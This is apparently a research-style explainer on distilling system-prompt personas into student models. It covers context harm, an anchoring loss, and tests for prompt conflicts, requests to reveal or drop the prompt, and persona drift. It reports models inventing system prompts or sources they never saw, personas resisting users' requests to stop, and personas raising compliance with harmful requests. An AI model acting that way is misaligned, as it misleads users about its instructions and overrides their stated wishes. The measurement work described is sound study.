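In 2026, Wang and colleagues found that restoring the prompt can also make a student less accurate. They used on-policy distillation to train system prompts, game advice and guidance for solving mathematics problems into students, then tested each student with and without the original context. In 8 of 14 configurations, restoring the context lowered accuracy, and many answers that had been correct without it became wrong.

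Their measure, context harm, is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong:

$$\text{Harm} = P(\text{wrong with context}\mid\text{correct without context})$$

Before training, Llama-3.2-3B scored 60.0% on medical questions without its prompt and 73.2% with it. The distilled student scored 74.8% without the prompt, so distillation had worked by the usual test. But when the prompt was restored, the student's score fell to 65.3%. On a test of 500 questions, that means it gained about 11 new correct answers but lost about 59 of its original 374, a harm of about 16%.

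Ordinary distillation doesn't prevent this because its loss covers only the student without the prompt. Wang and colleagues add a second term, called No-Context Anchoring:

$$L = L_{OPD} + \beta\,D_{KL}\big(\text{sg}[q_x]\,\|\,q_{x,c}\big)$$

$L_{OPD}$ is the usual on-policy distillation loss, $q_x$ is the student's distribution over replies without the context, and $q_{x,c}$ is its distribution with the context. The stop-gradient sg treats $q_x$ as fixed, so the second term changes only how the student behaves with the context. The weight $\beta$ was 0.5 in most experiments. The method requires one extra pass through the model per training step. By Pinsker's inequality, a small second term limits how much the context can change behavior.

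Anchoring reduced harm in 12 of the 14 configurations. Across all 14, the average reduction was 7.2 percentage points and the median was under four. One configuration of the puzzle game Sokoban accounts for about a third of the total reduction.

| Task and student | Score without context | Score with context | Context harm | Harm after anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 | 1.6 |
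| Sokoban, Qwen3-1.7B | 51.0 | 32.8 | 35.7 | 2.4 |
| FrozenLake (a grid game), Qwen3-1.7B | 73.4 | 86.5 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 61.7 | 61.6 | 15.9 | 14.3 |

In the FrozenLake configuration, the student still benefited from the advice, but anchoring weakened that benefit. The student's score with the advice fell from 86.5% to 70.1%.

The mathematics result shows why context harm should be measured against a noise floor. Accuracy was almost the same with and without the context, but the answers were sampled at random, so some would have changed between two runs without the context. In the Juno example, if Student A has a 60% chance of joking with or without the prompt, 40% of the replies that contain a joke on the first run will not contain one on the second. A naive calculation would give a context harm of 40%, even though the prompt doesn't affect how often the student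 jokes. The developer should subtract the rate found by running the student twice without the prompt, or compare joke rates instead.

None of these tasks involved a persona, and Wang and colleagues trained each configuration only once. The results also don't directly contradict *Prompt Baking*, which trained on replies written by the teacher, mostly used worked examples on the benchmarks, and reported average accuracy, which can rise even when some correct answers become wrong. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence on characters. Their student had only a short summary of its character, and its performance with that summary was 0.86 times its performance with the full profile, so restoring the rest of the profile still helped.

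For Juno, the developer should test each student with and without the persona prompt and compare both results with the teacher's. The version without it should have a properly empty system prompt. (Wang and colleagues deleted the text but kept the markers around it.) Adding the prompt back might make A joke too often, but it might also restore B's name or stop C from joking with distressed users. An edited prompt, such as one that asks for fewer jokes, is also worth testing, because a student trained to give the same replies with and without its original prompt might ignore the edit.

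### A second system prompt

A business that uses Juno in its own app might add the system prompt "You are Vesta, a formal assistant. Never joke." The student receives only this prompt, with the Juno persona still in its weights. The teacher's input depends on what the developer wants the new prompt to do. If it should replace the persona, the right reference is the base model with only the Vesta prompt. If it should add to the persona, the teacher should receive both prompts, and their order and wording may affect which one it follows.

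A trained character may blend with one assigned by a prompt. Lu and colleagues gave models system prompts for 50 roles close to the ordinary assistant, such as lawyer and researcher, then asked questions such as "Who are you?" The models typically took on the role but still identified themselves as AI. Similarly, a student trained to be Juno and then prompted to be Vesta might call itself Vesta but keep making jokes as Juno does, or call itself Juno but answer in Vesta's formal style.

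The developer can label each reply as Vesta, Juno or a blend and compare the proportions, since a single score for following the new prompt would hide such mixtures. Suppose the reference model's replies are 80% Vesta, 5% Juno and 15% a blend, while the student's are 50%, 10% and 40%. The total variation distance between the two label distributions is (30 + 5 + 25)/2 = 30 percentage points, mostly because the student produces more blends and fewer purely Vesta replies.

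A student trained on one prompt may still work well with unrelated prompts. Bhargava and colleagues trained students on worked examples for one benchmark, then gave them the examples for other benchmarks, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4%. The effects of contradictory prompts are harder to predict. When they trained a model first on the statement that Joe Biden was staying in the presidential race and then on the statement that he was dropping out, the result differed from training in the opposite order. Changing that order requires new training, whereas an operator can reorder two prompts in seconds.

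### Requests to state the instructions

When a user asks Juno to repeat its system prompt, the teacher can copy it word for word. The student has no prompt, so it may say that, describe what it has learned about itself, or invent a prompt.

Students can often recall a prompt's content when it isn't in the conversation. Bhargava and colleagues trained a model on two news items about the arrest and release of Telegram's founder, then asked it 20 questions about them. It answered 77.5% correctly, compared with 80% when the items were in the prompt and 5% with neither the training nor the prompt. When the model was trained on only one item, the gap between training and prompting was 10 to 12.5 points. With so few questions, these differences are rough estimates.

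The model was less reliable at identifying where its information came from. It correctly attributed the news to its training in one reply, but in another, after training on a headline about a typhoon, it cited "current weather reports" that it hadn't seen. A student of Juno could similarly claim to be following a system prompt, much as Yang, Qin and colleagues' student referred to a solution it hadn't been given.

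Three measurements separate these cases:

- the longest run of words that the reply shares with the persona prompt
- the share of the prompt's instructions that the reply states correctly
- the share of replies that claim instructions the student never received

When asked for its system prompt, the teacher may recite it, while the student truthfully answers that it has none. The two responses don't match, but most operators would prefer the honest answer, and some remove the prompt partly to keep its wording private. Evaluators can reasonably report this test separately and not count the mismatch against the student's overall fidelity.

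### Requests to drop the role

When a user says "Please stop joking and answer normally," the teacher's context contains two conflicting instructions, the persona prompt and the user's request. The student's context contains only the request, because its tendency to joke comes from its weights. In tests by Maiya and colleagues, trained personas persisted more reliably than prompted ones, both after such instructions and after a generic first answer, which suggests that the student may be more likely to keep joking.

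Sturgeon and colleagues tested a milder challenge than an order to drop the role. They put a claim that the character would have believed into the model's previous reply, such as Darwin saying that an invisible ether carries light. The user then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Llama 3.3 70B defended the claim only 14.2% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning but 62.3% after Open Character Training. The model with ordinary fine-tuning had answered 98.4% of identity questions in character, so a model can do well on those questions and still abandon the character's beliefs when a user questions them. Both models had the persona prompt in their context, so these figures don't show how a prompt-free student would respond.

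More resistance to user requests isn't necessarily better. If Juno's teacher stops joking in 95% of conversations where a user asks it to, a student that stops in only 50% is less faithful and more annoying. The developer should measure the joke rate in the next reply and again five turns later, since a model may comply once and then resume. The developer should test requests to abandon the name separately, because an operator may want Juno to stop joking on request but still say that it is Juno.

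### Is the target the teacher or the persona description?

A student that still jokes at turn 60, when its teacher has nearly stopped, fails if it was meant to match the teacher, but not if it was meant to match the character described in the prompt.

The teacher is the better-defined target, since only its replies show how much dry humor is right. The distillation loss also trains the student to match the teacher, with no exception for long conversations. Matching the teacher may also be safer. In *Persistent Personas?*, models with personas initially complied with harmful requests more often than the same models without personas, and this difference shrank as the personas faded. A student whose persona never fades might keep complying more often. Anyone who approved the teacher after testing it in long conversations also approved its later, safer behavior.

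The case for measuring the student against the description is that its author never asked Juno to stop following it. *Persistent Personas?* gives the example of a tutor that should ask students questions but starts giving them the answers. The answers may be correct, but the tutor is no longer doing its job, and a perfect copy would fail in the same way. The argument that people approved the teacher's behavior is also weak if they tested it only in short conversations, because then nobody approved what it does at turn 60.

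When the teacher forgets its persona during a conversation, and nobody tested or wanted that forgetting, the persona description seems a better target for the student than the teacher's behavior. But it is hard to measure how well the student matches a description, and an LLM judge given the prompt would tend to reward exaggeration. One solution is to insert the persona prompt again just before the message being tested. The reminded teacher has the same conversation history, and its joke rate shows how it interprets the description when the prompt is recent. Repeating an instruction can also strengthen it, so the developer should first check that a reminder at turn 1 doesn't raise the joke rate.

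Let $r_S$, $r_T$ and $r_R$ be the joke rates of the student, the ordinary teacher and the reminded teacher at a given turn. The two distances to report are

$$d_{teacher} = |r_S-r_T|, \qquad d_{persona} = |r_S-r_R|$$

With invented rates for ordinary requests, the report might look like this.

| Turn | Teacher | Reminded teacher | Student A | Distance from teacher | Distance from persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
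| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 20 | 45% | 60% | 58% | 13 points | 2 points |
| 60 | 25% | 60% | 55% | 30 points | 5 points |

The two distances always add up to at least the gap between the ordinary and reminded teachers:

$$d_{teacher}+d_{persona} \ge |r_T-r_R|$$

At turn 60 that gap is 35 points, so no student could pass both tests with a margin of five points for each distance. The developer therefore has to choose the target before seeing the results, and can choose differently for different rules. Either target may be reasonable for ordinary jokes, but the prompt gives an explicit rule for distressed users. A student that begins joking with them at turn 60 shouldn't pass just because the teacher does the same.
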